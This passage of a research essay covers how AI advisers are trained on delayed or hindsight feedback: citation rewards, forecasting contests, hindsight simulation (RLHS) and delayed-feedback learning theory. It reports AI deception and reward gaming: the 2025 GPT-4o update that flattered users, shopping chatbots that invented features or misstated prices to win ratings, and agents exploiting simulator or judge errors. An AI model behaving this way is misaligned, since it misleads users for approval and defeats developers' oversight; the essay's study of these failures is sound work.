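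Chai and colleagues also prove that rubric rewards can have the same average effect on training as outcome rewards, with less noise. The proof assumes that the rubric's scores are calibrated, meaning roughly that they match the final reward expected at that stage. Calibration can be checked only on settled questions, so a rubric works best as a supplement to outcomes. The battery funder could use a rubric to train its adviser from the first day, and check against old grants whether well-scored reasoning led to better forecasts. A rubric score is still a foresight evaluation, and an agent may learn to write reasoning that impresses the judge.

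### Citations as a collective verdict

Scientific reputation is a matter of judgment, but a citation count combines many researchers' decisions about what to cite into a number that software can look up. Citations therefore provide a kind of delayed judgment without a panel of reviewers, and archives of old papers already contain a huge number of them.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of about 98,000 AI papers for testing predictions about science. One task is to use a paper's title, abstract, authors and most important references to predict how many citations it will collect in its first 12 months. Models can train on about 45,000 papers from October 2023 to September 2024 and are tested on about 53,000 from the following year. The dataset gives each author's publication and citation record as it stood when the paper came out, since today's figures would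 leak information about the paper's success. The average paper collected between five and six citations in its first year.

A developer could also use scientists' later citations in RLHF instead of raters' immediate preferences. The reward model would learn from pairs of papers from the same field and month, one cited much more than the other.

Pairing papers by field and month corrects for the advantage of older papers and popular fields, but not for fame. If flawed papers from famous laboratories averaged 12 citations and sound papers from unknown laboratories averaged 6, many pairs would train the model to prefer the flawed paper. Hiding the authors' names would help, but the model could still learn to favour the topics and writing style of famous laboratories.

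Ajith and colleagues call citation counts "an imperfect proxy for scientific impact" and treat them as a measure of early attention. Impact also differs from quality. Researchers cite papers to criticise them, or because everyone else does, and a careful study that finds no effect may attract little notice. A citation count is reasonable evidence that other researchers noticed a paper, but much weaker evidence that it was right or worth funding. If the battery project made batteries cheaper to produce but led to few papers, a model trained on citations would rate it a poor choice.

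Training on past reception may also favour familiar ideas. When Ajith and colleagues combined several prediction models to simulate a year of new research, the simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. The researchers did not train those models to seek citations, but a funder would want to check for the same tendency in an adviser trained on citations.

### AI forecasters and professionals in late 2026

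By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as professionals on questions that settle within a few months. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

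| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest figure, a 0.26-point lead for the professionals over a team of the best bots. That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depends on selecting the best ones. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

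Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last polled the superforecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those results. De Neufville, a professional forecaster who writes Telling the Future and also works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but concluded in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that it was now close. At that point, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished in the top two places, the first time an AI had won the contest.

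Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* cites the company's work for clients, which it admits is a small sample, and the large lead that professionals held on Metaculus. That lead largely disappeared in the 2026 tournaments. Prediction markets may still be ahead of AI. On the 126 Polymarket questions that Chai and colleagues used, the market's Brier score was 0.134 and the best AI agent's was 0.147.

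None of these contests tests forecasts as far ahead as the funder's five years. All the questions in the spring tournament settled between January and May 2026, and today's AI systems are too new to have a record on questions that take five years to settle.

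## Showing evaluators the consequences before they give feedback

Events eventually settle forecasting questions, but people mostly ask AI systems for advice, and developers usually train the systems to give it using users' reactions. A shopper who clicks "thumbs up" on a recommendation hasn't bought anything yet, so a chatbot can earn approval by making people too hopeful, as the shopping chatbot mentioned earlier did. One remedy is to collect the rating after the evaluator has seen the consequences of the advice, or a simulation of its possible consequences.

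### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that trained GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly on such clicks. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

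The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's pre-release evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and records how they respond. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

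The A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault in the click feedback because it relied largely on the same kind of first impression. Fortune quoted journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons, but users hate flattery once it is everywhere.

The episode shows that immediate approval can mislead even a developer that has a great deal of data. It is weaker evidence about inflated expectations, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account is about agreeable answers, not users who followed bad advice and regretted it.

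OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Neither post gives results. Return visits come later than a click, but they still don't show whether the advice was good, because someone who was falsely reassured may come back for more.

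### Two ways to value the same advice

Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping chatbot, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). It adds two steps to RLHF:

1. A user talks to the chatbot.
2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying something. In training, a language model usually plays the user.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, generates a plausible outcome.
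4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome gives feedback.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot to earn better feedback, as in ordinary RLHF.

The argument for the method starts from the user's utility after the conversation, which ends at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the user's action, θ stands for the user's preferences, γ is the discount factor, and r is the reward at each step. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. EU(s, z) is the average utility of a user with state of mind z in a world whose true state is s. The two values are then

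foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs;

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model.

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does, but in the foresight value it also determines which facts the calculation uses. Under the hindsight value, a false claim about a television can still change which one the customer buys, but not what they find when they open the box.

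This works only if the world model is independent of what the chatbot told the user. When the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

### One television in numbers

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A has 8K and costs $1,860, B costs $1,010 but its resolution is not listed, and C has 8K and costs $1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

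The paper doesn't put a money value on these outcomes, but some made-up figures show how the training incentive changes. Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this customer and any other television is worth $600. Buying B gains the customer 2,000 − 1,010 = $990 if it has 8K and loses them 1,010 − 600 = $410 if it doesn't. Buying C gains them 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 either way. Which recommendation earns better feedback depends on the assumed chance that B has 8K.

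| Source of the facts | Chance that B has 8K | Average benefit of B | Benefit of C | Advice that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who believes the chatbot | 100% | $990 | $562 | B |
| Accurate simulator | 20% | −$130 | $562 | C |
| Inaccurate simulator | 50% | $290 | $562 | C |
| Very inaccurate simulator | 80% | $710 | $562 | B |
| Simulator that reads the conversation and believes it | 100% | $990 | $562 | B |

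The simulator can be wrong by 30 percentage points and still reward the right advice, which supports the paper's claim that simulated outcomes can help even when they are inaccurate. The last row shows why it must be independent of the chatbot, since the original problem returns if the simulator's predictions assume the chatbot's claims are true.

The fourth row shows a problem that independence doesn't solve. Training favours B once the simulator puts the chance above about 69%. Liang and colleagues rightly point out that the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate errors that don't depend on its output, but it can still learn where those errors are. If the simulator overrates televisions with unlisted resolutions, training will teach the chatbot to recommend them.

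Sharing a network between the adviser and the simulator could also weaken the independence, because training that changes the advice might change the predictions as well. A developer could prevent this by using a frozen copy of the model as the simulator.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem is about how much of the future the evaluator sees. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits, r_min and r_max, and that the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational", which means they usually prefer the better of two outcomes but make more mistakes when the two are close in value. The evaluator prefers an outcome with total discounted reward R₁ over one with R₂ with probability σ(β(R₁ − R₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and a larger β means a more reliable evaluator.

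The theorem states that an evaluator who sees N steps of consequences will prefer the first outcome with a probability in the range

σ(β(R₁ − R₂ ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ))).

The term after ± is the largest effect the unseen future could have. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, so with enough hindsight the evaluator's feedback gets arbitrarily close to that of someone who sees everything. Ordinary RLHF is the case where N = 0.

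How soon this becomes useful depends on the discount factor. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.9, rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 1, and the first outcome is truly better by 2. An evaluator who saw everything would prefer it 88% of the time.

| Years of consequences shown | Largest effect of the unseen future | Guaranteed range for the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.1% to nearly 100% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4% to 99.9% |
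| 20 | 1.1 | 71% to 96% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 88% to 89% |

The guarantee is almost uninformative for the battery funder's five-year wait. Five years of evidence would probably help far more than this worst-case bound implies, but that is a claim about battery research and doesn't follow from the theorem. A television's resolution is a much easier case because one step of hindsight reveals it.

The theorem also takes the outcomes as given. If they come from a simulator, the evaluator's feedback approaches what the evaluator would prefer if the simulation were true. The case for simulated hindsight therefore depends on the independence argument and on the simulator being good enough. The theory assumes that the preferences θ stay fixed, so it does not cover an adviser that changes what people want.

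### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. A customer chooses between three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features, one of which is essential. The customer can't see the features and has to ask a chatbot, which has information about most of them. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy, and judged which store gave the better service.

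The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the chatbots on another 1,200 examples. In one condition, the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the decision. With partial hindsight, it first received information about the item it had bought. With oracle hindsight, it first received information about all the items. An AI judge gave the feedback in every condition, so differences in the results come from the information the judge had.

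Llama-2-7B failed most clearly when it was trained on immediate feedback with PPO, an algorithm in which the chatbot keeps producing new answers as it learns. Simulated customers mostly rated it 5 out of 5, but its average "true utility", an objective score for the customer's decision, was −0.71. When it was trained with partial hindsight instead, the ratings stayed high and true utility rose to 0.18.

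Immediate feedback left a smaller gap between ratings and utility when the researchers used DPO, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. This fits the theory, because a chatbot that can try new answers during training has more opportunities to find claims that please customers, whether or not they are true.

For the experiment with human shoppers, the researchers recruited 200 people online and assigned them to ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and ten used a version trained with partial hindsight. Both versions were trained with DPO. Participants rated the service twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought a product learned whether it met their requirements, and at the end they chose whether to keep or return it.

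| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. People's first ratings were correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained with immediate feedback (p = 0.47). Across the ten scenarios, the hallucination rate, or how often a chatbot makes things up, was 80% with immediate feedback and zero with hindsight.

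The later satisfaction ratings differed by far more than chance would explain (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but the result applies less widely than that figure suggests. Participants read answers the researchers had generated in advance, so the hundred people in each group reacted to a chatbot's behaviour in only ten scenarios. They also shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them, with none of their own money at stake, and typically finished in about five minutes.

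### What a satisfied customer never finds out

Partial hindsight can miss a false claim, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualify, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so hindsight did not reveal that the customer had overpaid by $180.

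The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but it is possible only because the shop is simulated and has a complete product list. The 2031 panel has no such list and can only imagine the recycling project's results.

Another limitation is that people who bought nothing in the human study received no new information before their second rating. Their hindsight feedback would therefore not correct a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

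Advice can also change what people check for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that accurate advice can make final decisions worse, even when the user is perfectly rational. Suppose a customer is equally unsure about two products, choosing the wrong one costs $300, and reading the specifications takes time worth $50 and always reveals the right one. Without advice, guessing would cost $150 on average, so the customer reads the specifications and always chooses correctly. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time recommends a product, following its advice costs $30 on average, which is less than $50, so the customer stops reading and chooses correctly only 90% of the time.

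This customer is better off overall, because the time saved is worth more than the extra mistakes. But someone who judged only the purchases would conclude that the advice did harm, and someone who judged only the customer's satisfaction might miss the mistakes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* therefore recommends measuring what people check afterwards as well as what they decide. In the simulated shop, customers could ask only the chatbot, so the experiments couldn't detect this effect.

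### Results outside the shop

The version of the paper published in the Findings of ACL 2026 adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight improved on ordinary RLHF in these tasks too. Both are similar to shopping, since a user asks about some options, picks one and finds out whether it suits them.

The researchers also ran the chatbots on general benchmarks with no further training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, chatbots trained with partial hindsight did better than those trained on immediate feedback, for both models and both training algorithms. They also did better on HaluEval, which tests for made-up information. The next table shows some results for Llama-3-8B on TrustLLM, a broader benchmark.

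| | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on hallucination tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusal to reveal private information (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Immediate feedback made the model slightly worse on all three measures, while hindsight feedback made it better. The changes in sycophancy are small. The privacy result is more surprising, because shopping for televisions has nothing to do with private information. Perhaps a chatbot that learns to admit when a feature isn't listed becomes more cautious in general. If so, the benchmark results reflect a change of habit that happens to help on these tests, though the dishwasher example shows that withholding information isn't always honest.

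Both chatbots were small even when the researchers chose them, and much stronger models are now in everyday use. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI improves, because better world models will produce more realistic outcomes. But a stronger chatbot would also be better at finding the simulator's mistakes, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### Whether simulated customers judge as people do

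Llama-3.1-70B provided all the training feedback, while the people in the human study tested the finished chatbots. To check whether the model's judgments matched people's, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

A judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of matching it ten times out of ten. Majority votes also hide disagreement. If 18 of the 30 people prefer one store, a judge that sides with them disagrees with the other 12.

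Predicting individuals is harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model simulated the responses of the buyers in an earlier experiment. Its predictions were correct 61.6% of the time, and its accuracy was above 50% for about four-fifths of the buyers. The tasks were different, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a chatbot trained to please the average simulated customer may serve people with unusual needs badly. Liang and colleagues suggest personalised simulations as future work.

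*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) offers a way to make simulated users more realistic. The method starts with a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several language models play the user from that description, and AI judges compare their behaviour with the real person's. The judges note what the simulations got right and wrong, and another model uses these notes to revise the description. This could improve the first half of hindsight simulation, in which a simulated user decides what to do, but it would not improve the prediction of what happens next.

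### Consequences that take years

In the shop, the main consequence is whether a product has a particular feature, and the scenario's data usually contains the answer. For the battery funder, the simulator would have to invent five years of research, including failed experiments, departures and competitors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes, and propose simulations that adapt as events unfold.

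If a simulator could do this well, the funder might not need a trained adviser at all. The funder could simulate both projects many times and show the results to its experts, who would still have to decide which results they valued more. Training would then mainly make the advice cheaper. If the simulator did this badly, the adviser would learn which kinds of project the simulator overestimated. In the television example, a large error could leave the ranking unchanged because B was a much worse choice than C, but a funder mostly needs help with close decisions, where a small error can reverse the ranking.

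Chance also matters more over five years. If one in five televisions like B has 8K, one in five customers will be delighted with a chatbot that made up the claim. Averaging over many customers corrects for this, but the funder has only one battery project. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, makes a related criticism of methods that learn only from what happened after an action. These methods ignore whether the agent could have anticipated the result when it acted, so it learns the same lesson from foreseeable and unforeseeable failures.

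*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains foresight directly from hindsight. Before a task, a model writes down the knowledge it may need or the pitfalls it may meet. A "teacher" that has also seen how the attempt went evaluates the same text, and training brings the model's predictions closer to the teacher's. The method needs no human evaluator, but it requires tasks whose results software can verify, which excludes most questions that a panel would have to settle.

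Real delayed feedback would remove the need for a simulator. Liang and colleagues presented the idea in that form in an early version of the paper, from 2024, and in its abstract they attributed the benefit to the hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". A shop could test this by asking customers for a rating after a month of use and training on the answers. The human study was close to such a test because real people changed their ratings once they knew more, but the chatbots had been trained on simulated feedback. Every rating in a real trial would also arrive a month after the advice.

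## What delay does to a learning algorithm

While a shop waits a month for its customers' ratings, its chatbot keeps advising people without that feedback, and customers who haven't complained yet look the same as satisfied ones. The chatbot may also have changed by the time a rating arrives, and the training software still has to work out which of many earlier actions led to the rating. These problems all get worse as the delay grows, and researchers have mostly studied them at delays far shorter than the battery funder's five years.

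### Deciding while verdicts are outstanding

Theorists use regret to measure how much slow learning adds to a learner's losses. In each of T rounds, the learner makes a decision and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single choice that would have done best if repeated in every round. If the learner sees each loss immediately, good algorithms for many problems keep regret to about √T, whatever the sequence of losses. Over 10,000 rounds that is 100, ignoring constant factors, or 0.01 per round.

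If feedback on each decision arrives d rounds late, the best possible guarantee grows to about

√((d + 1)T).

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace this rate to work by Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002. The trick behind it is to run d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. With a delay of 99 rounds, the copy that decides in round 1 decides again in round 101, after its feedback has arrived, so no copy ever experiences a delay. Each copy handles T/(d + 1) rounds, and the total regret is

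(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T).

Over 10,000 rounds, each of the 100 copies makes 100 decisions and has a regret of about 10, for a total of 1,000, which is ten times the bound without delay. The learner would need a million rounds to get back to a regret of 0.01 per round.

In the worst case, no algorithm does better than the rotation, even though its copies never share what they learn. Suppose the losses change only once every 100 rounds. Feedback about the new losses then arrives too late to help before they change again, so the 10,000 rounds amount to 100 decisions with stakes 100 times as large.

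A funder that makes 20 decisions a year and waits five years for each verdict is in almost exactly this position, because it makes about 99 more decisions between each decision and its verdict. After 20 years and 400 decisions, the bound is √(100 × 400) = 200, or 0.5 per decision, which is a weak guarantee when the worst possible loss is 1.

The worst case may be too pessimistic, however. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies regret when the losses can follow any pattern, but only adds to it when outcomes come from a fixed distribution. The addition is roughly proportional to the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once. In the 10,000-round example, delay would add about 100 to the regret instead of 900. Research funding is probably somewhere between the two cases, since the signs of a good battery proposal change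 over time but nobody picks the outcomes to mislead the funder.

A few very slow verdicts among many quick ones do little harm. Suppose there are T = 10,000 rounds, and one verdict takes all of them to arrive while the rest arrive immediately. A bound based on the longest delay, √(T × longest delay), gives 10,000, which guarantees nothing. Ryabchenko and colleagues use the total delay instead, and their bound of about √(total delay) + √T gives 200.

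### When "not yet" looks like "no"

Online advertisers often pay only if a user who clicks on an advertisement later buys something, which can take a month. If the training software counts every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure, it will underestimate recent advertisements. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced the standard remedy of training two models together, one to predict whether the user will ever buy and the other to predict how long a purchase takes.

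Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write the model out. Let p be the chance of an eventual purchase. The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. For a click of age a,

P(purchase seen) = p(1 − e^(−λa))

P(nothing yet) = (1 − p) + p·e^(−λa).

The second formula adds the users who will never buy to those who will buy later. As time passes after the click, the later buyers make up a smaller share of the total, so not having bought yet becomes stronger evidence that a user never will.

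The same formulas apply to grants. Suppose 30% of quick projects eventually produce a usable product, taking one year on average, and 40% of slow projects do, taking five years on average.

| Years since the grant | Apparent success rate, quick projects | Apparent success rate, slow projects | Chance that a slow project with no product yet will still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 7% | 35% |
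| 2 | 26% | 13% | 31% |
| 5 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 35% | 8% |
| True rate | 30% | 40% | |

For almost seven years, the quick projects look better in the record, although the slow ones are more likely to succeed. If the funder keeps making new grants and trains on all of them, the recent grants will keep the data biased. A panel that rules on every project after the same interval avoids this, because it reports failures as well as successes.

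Correcting the bias requires knowing how long successes usually take. Advertisers can learn this quickly. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of purchases in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day. When the delay averages five years, it is hard to tell from early data whether successes are common but slow or rarer but quicker. After a year, a true success rate of 40% with an average delay of five years produces 7.3% visible successes, while a true rate of 20% with an average delay of two and a half years produces 6.6%.

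Safari and colleagues also found that, on Criteo clicks, Chapelle's method had trouble converging during the first two weeks, when few purchases were known. Their alternative corrects the naive estimate, roughly by dividing the apparent success rate by the share of successes that should have arrived so far. It took about two minutes to run instead of 42, but it also needs an estimate of the delay.

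Waiting for complete labels can also make a model worse. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's advertising models could badly hurt their performance, because campaigns changed so quickly. Twitter's system therefore recorded every advertisement as not clicked at once, and added a second record if the user clicked. If users click on 20 of 100 advertisements, the data contains 100 records of no click and 20 of a click, so a model trained without correction learns a click rate of 20/120, or 17%, instead of 20%. In live tests, training methods that corrected for the false records earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than training without correction.

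### A verdict on a policy that has changed

By the time a verdict arrives, training has usually changed the policy that made the decision. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each old result by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the adviser used to recommend battery projects 20% of the time and now recommends them 80% of the time. A verdict on an old battery recommendation gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a verdict on any other recommendation gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. These weights raise battery projects' share of the old records from 20% to 80%, which matches the current policy.

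Reweighting old records increases variance, especially for long sequences of actions, because the weights of the individual actions multiply. If each of 100 actions is 5% more likely under the new policy, the sequence's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 132. If each is 5% less likely, the weight is 0.006. A few old records can then dominate the update. Researchers measure this effect with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each record. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only about four.

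This already happens in ordinary language-model training, because developers save time by letting slightly outdated copies of a model generate the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates. Their method makes smaller updates when the effective sample size is low, and training stayed stable with data up to 128 updates old. Capping the weights, for example at 1, also reduces the noise, but the weighted results no longer have the right average.

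### Retroactive Advantage Correction

Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, applies capped weights to late rewards. The method is for training in which a quick, unreliable score is available immediately and a slower, better one, such as a human review, arrives several updates later. It has four steps:

1. Update the policy using the quick score, and put the case in a queue.
2. When the slow score arrives, subtract the quick score from it.
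3. Multiply the difference by the capped importance weight and by an age factor that shrinks with the delay.
4. Add the result to the advantage in the next update. The advantage measures how much better an action did than expected.

Suppose the quick score was 0.7, the slow score is 0.2, and it arrives ten updates later, when the policy is half as likely to take the same action. Under Raj's default setting, the age factor is e^(−10/1000), or 0.99. The correction is

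0.99 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.25.

Raj proves that the expected total of these corrections is (1 − η) times the total that immediate slow scores would have supplied, where η is the share of the correction that never gets back into training, for example because of the age factor. The proof assumes that the capped weights average 1 and, for any given action, don't depend on the difference between the two scores.

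Raj acknowledges that the first assumption holds exactly only if the policy hasn't changed. In the example of the adviser that went from 20% to 80%, the weights, capped at 1, average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so more than half of the correction could be lost. The guarantee also covers only the total, so individual answers can get the wrong credit even when the sum is right. In a test on real text, Raj added the correction for one answer to the advantage of whichever answer was being processed when the slow score arrived.

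The method did best on a toy problem with three states, two actions and an unchanging policy, where it reduced bias by a factor of 47.9. Pausing until each slow score arrived reduced bias by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long as ordinary training. The method was clearly faster than waiting, but not clearly more accurate, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily (20.9 to 151.3 for the method and 20.3 to 98.7 for waiting). On other randomly generated problems of the same size, the method reduced bias by an average factor of 17.9, which fell to 4.65 on problems with 20 states and eight actions.

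For the test on real text, Raj scored 500 answers from a language model. The correction brought the direction of the training signal much closer to what the slow scores would have given if they had arrived immediately, but it barely changed the signal's overall error when delays were irregular. The quick scorer was an untrained network, so almost any real information would have helped. Raj has not yet used the method to train a language model from start to finish.

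These delays are a few dozen updates at most. With the default setting, the age factor falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and to almost nothing after 10,000. A developer could offset this by multiplying the corrections by a larger constant, but the importance weights would still be unreliable after so many changes to the policy.

### One verdict on thousands of actions

Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. Suppose the adviser took 5,000 actions, including searches and calculations, before recommending the battery project. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, or 0.0002 bits per action on average.

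*VICT* (2026) points out that training methods often give every action in an attempt the same credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, warns that this rewards and penalises steps that had nothing to do with the result. These errors average out over many attempts, but slowly. If a particular search raises the chance of a favourable verdict from 50% to 52%, it takes about 10,000 verdicts, half with the search and half without, for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

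A return-redistribution method divides the final reward among the actions that seem to have produced it. The best known is RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). After every step, a neural network predicts the final reward, and each action receives the change in the prediction as its reward. The next table applies the idea to a made-up battery project, with a final reward of 1 if the panel approves.

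| Event | Predicted reward afterwards | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Project starts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Team orders standard equipment | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Team chooses an unstable material | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Team tests it early and replaces it | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| Panel approves the project | 1.00 | +0.35 |

The redistributed rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. Every attempt keeps the same total, so the best policy doesn't change, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions speed up learning because the algorithm can judge an action by the reward that immediately follows.

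Delay slows standard methods badly. Some pass information about a reward backwards one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates these methods need to correct an initial error grows exponentially with the delay. Other methods average the final results of complete attempts, which also reflect unrelated events after the action.

In three small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives at every delay tested. Across 52 Atari video games, it learned faster than a strong standard algorithm in 32 and had the higher final score in 29. The overall advantage was modest, but the gains were largest in games with long delays. In Bowling, where the score came only at the end, RUDDER redistributed the reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method can create spurious rewards and struggles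 with very long sequences. In the Atari experiments, they limited it to chunks of 500 frames.

RUDDER divides credit for a verdict among the steps that led to it, but it does not make the verdict arrive sooner, because its predictor learns only from completed attempts. A funder could apply a trained predictor to unfinished projects, but its output would be a proxy signal. The predictor can also lead RUDDER to credit steps that are associated with success but don't cause it. If well-run teams tend to buy expensive microscopes, buying one may receive credit even if it contributed nothing.

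More recent methods adapt credit assignment to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes reward over segments of a model's written reasoning. *Self-Credit* (2026) has an agent cite its most important steps, then compares the cited steps across successful and failed attempts at the same task. The funder can't make that comparison because it has only one attempt at each project. *VICT* may be easier to adapt, because it gives extra credit to actions that software can trace to a particular check in the final test. A panel that explained its verdict could make similar links possible.

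### Five years in model generations

AI developers replace their leading models within months. If a new model appears every six months, ten generations will pass before the first judgment delivered five years after a decision arrives.

Importance weighting can't make a verdict on an old model's recommendation useful for training a new model. If the new model is 10% less likely to choose each word of a 1,000-word recommendation, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. But the funder can keep the proposals, the recommendation and the verdict, and use them to train any later model to predict verdicts, though the developer would still have to prevent leakage.

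The number of examples depends on how many decisions the funder makes each year and how long it has been collecting verdicts.

| Decisions per year | Verdicts after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

At 20 decisions a year, the funder would need 22 years to collect the 340 verdicts that can distinguish a forecaster who answers 70% from one who answers 60%. Matching the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used for training would take 261 years. A large public funder, or a group of funders that pooled their records, could do it within a decade.

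Even then, the verdicts might not be independent. A fall in the price of lithium could change the panel's view of every battery project at once. If every pair of n verdicts has a correlation of r, they estimate an average about as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent verdicts would. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 verdicts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about ten. Verdicts from different fields and panels would therefore help much more than additional verdicts on batteries.

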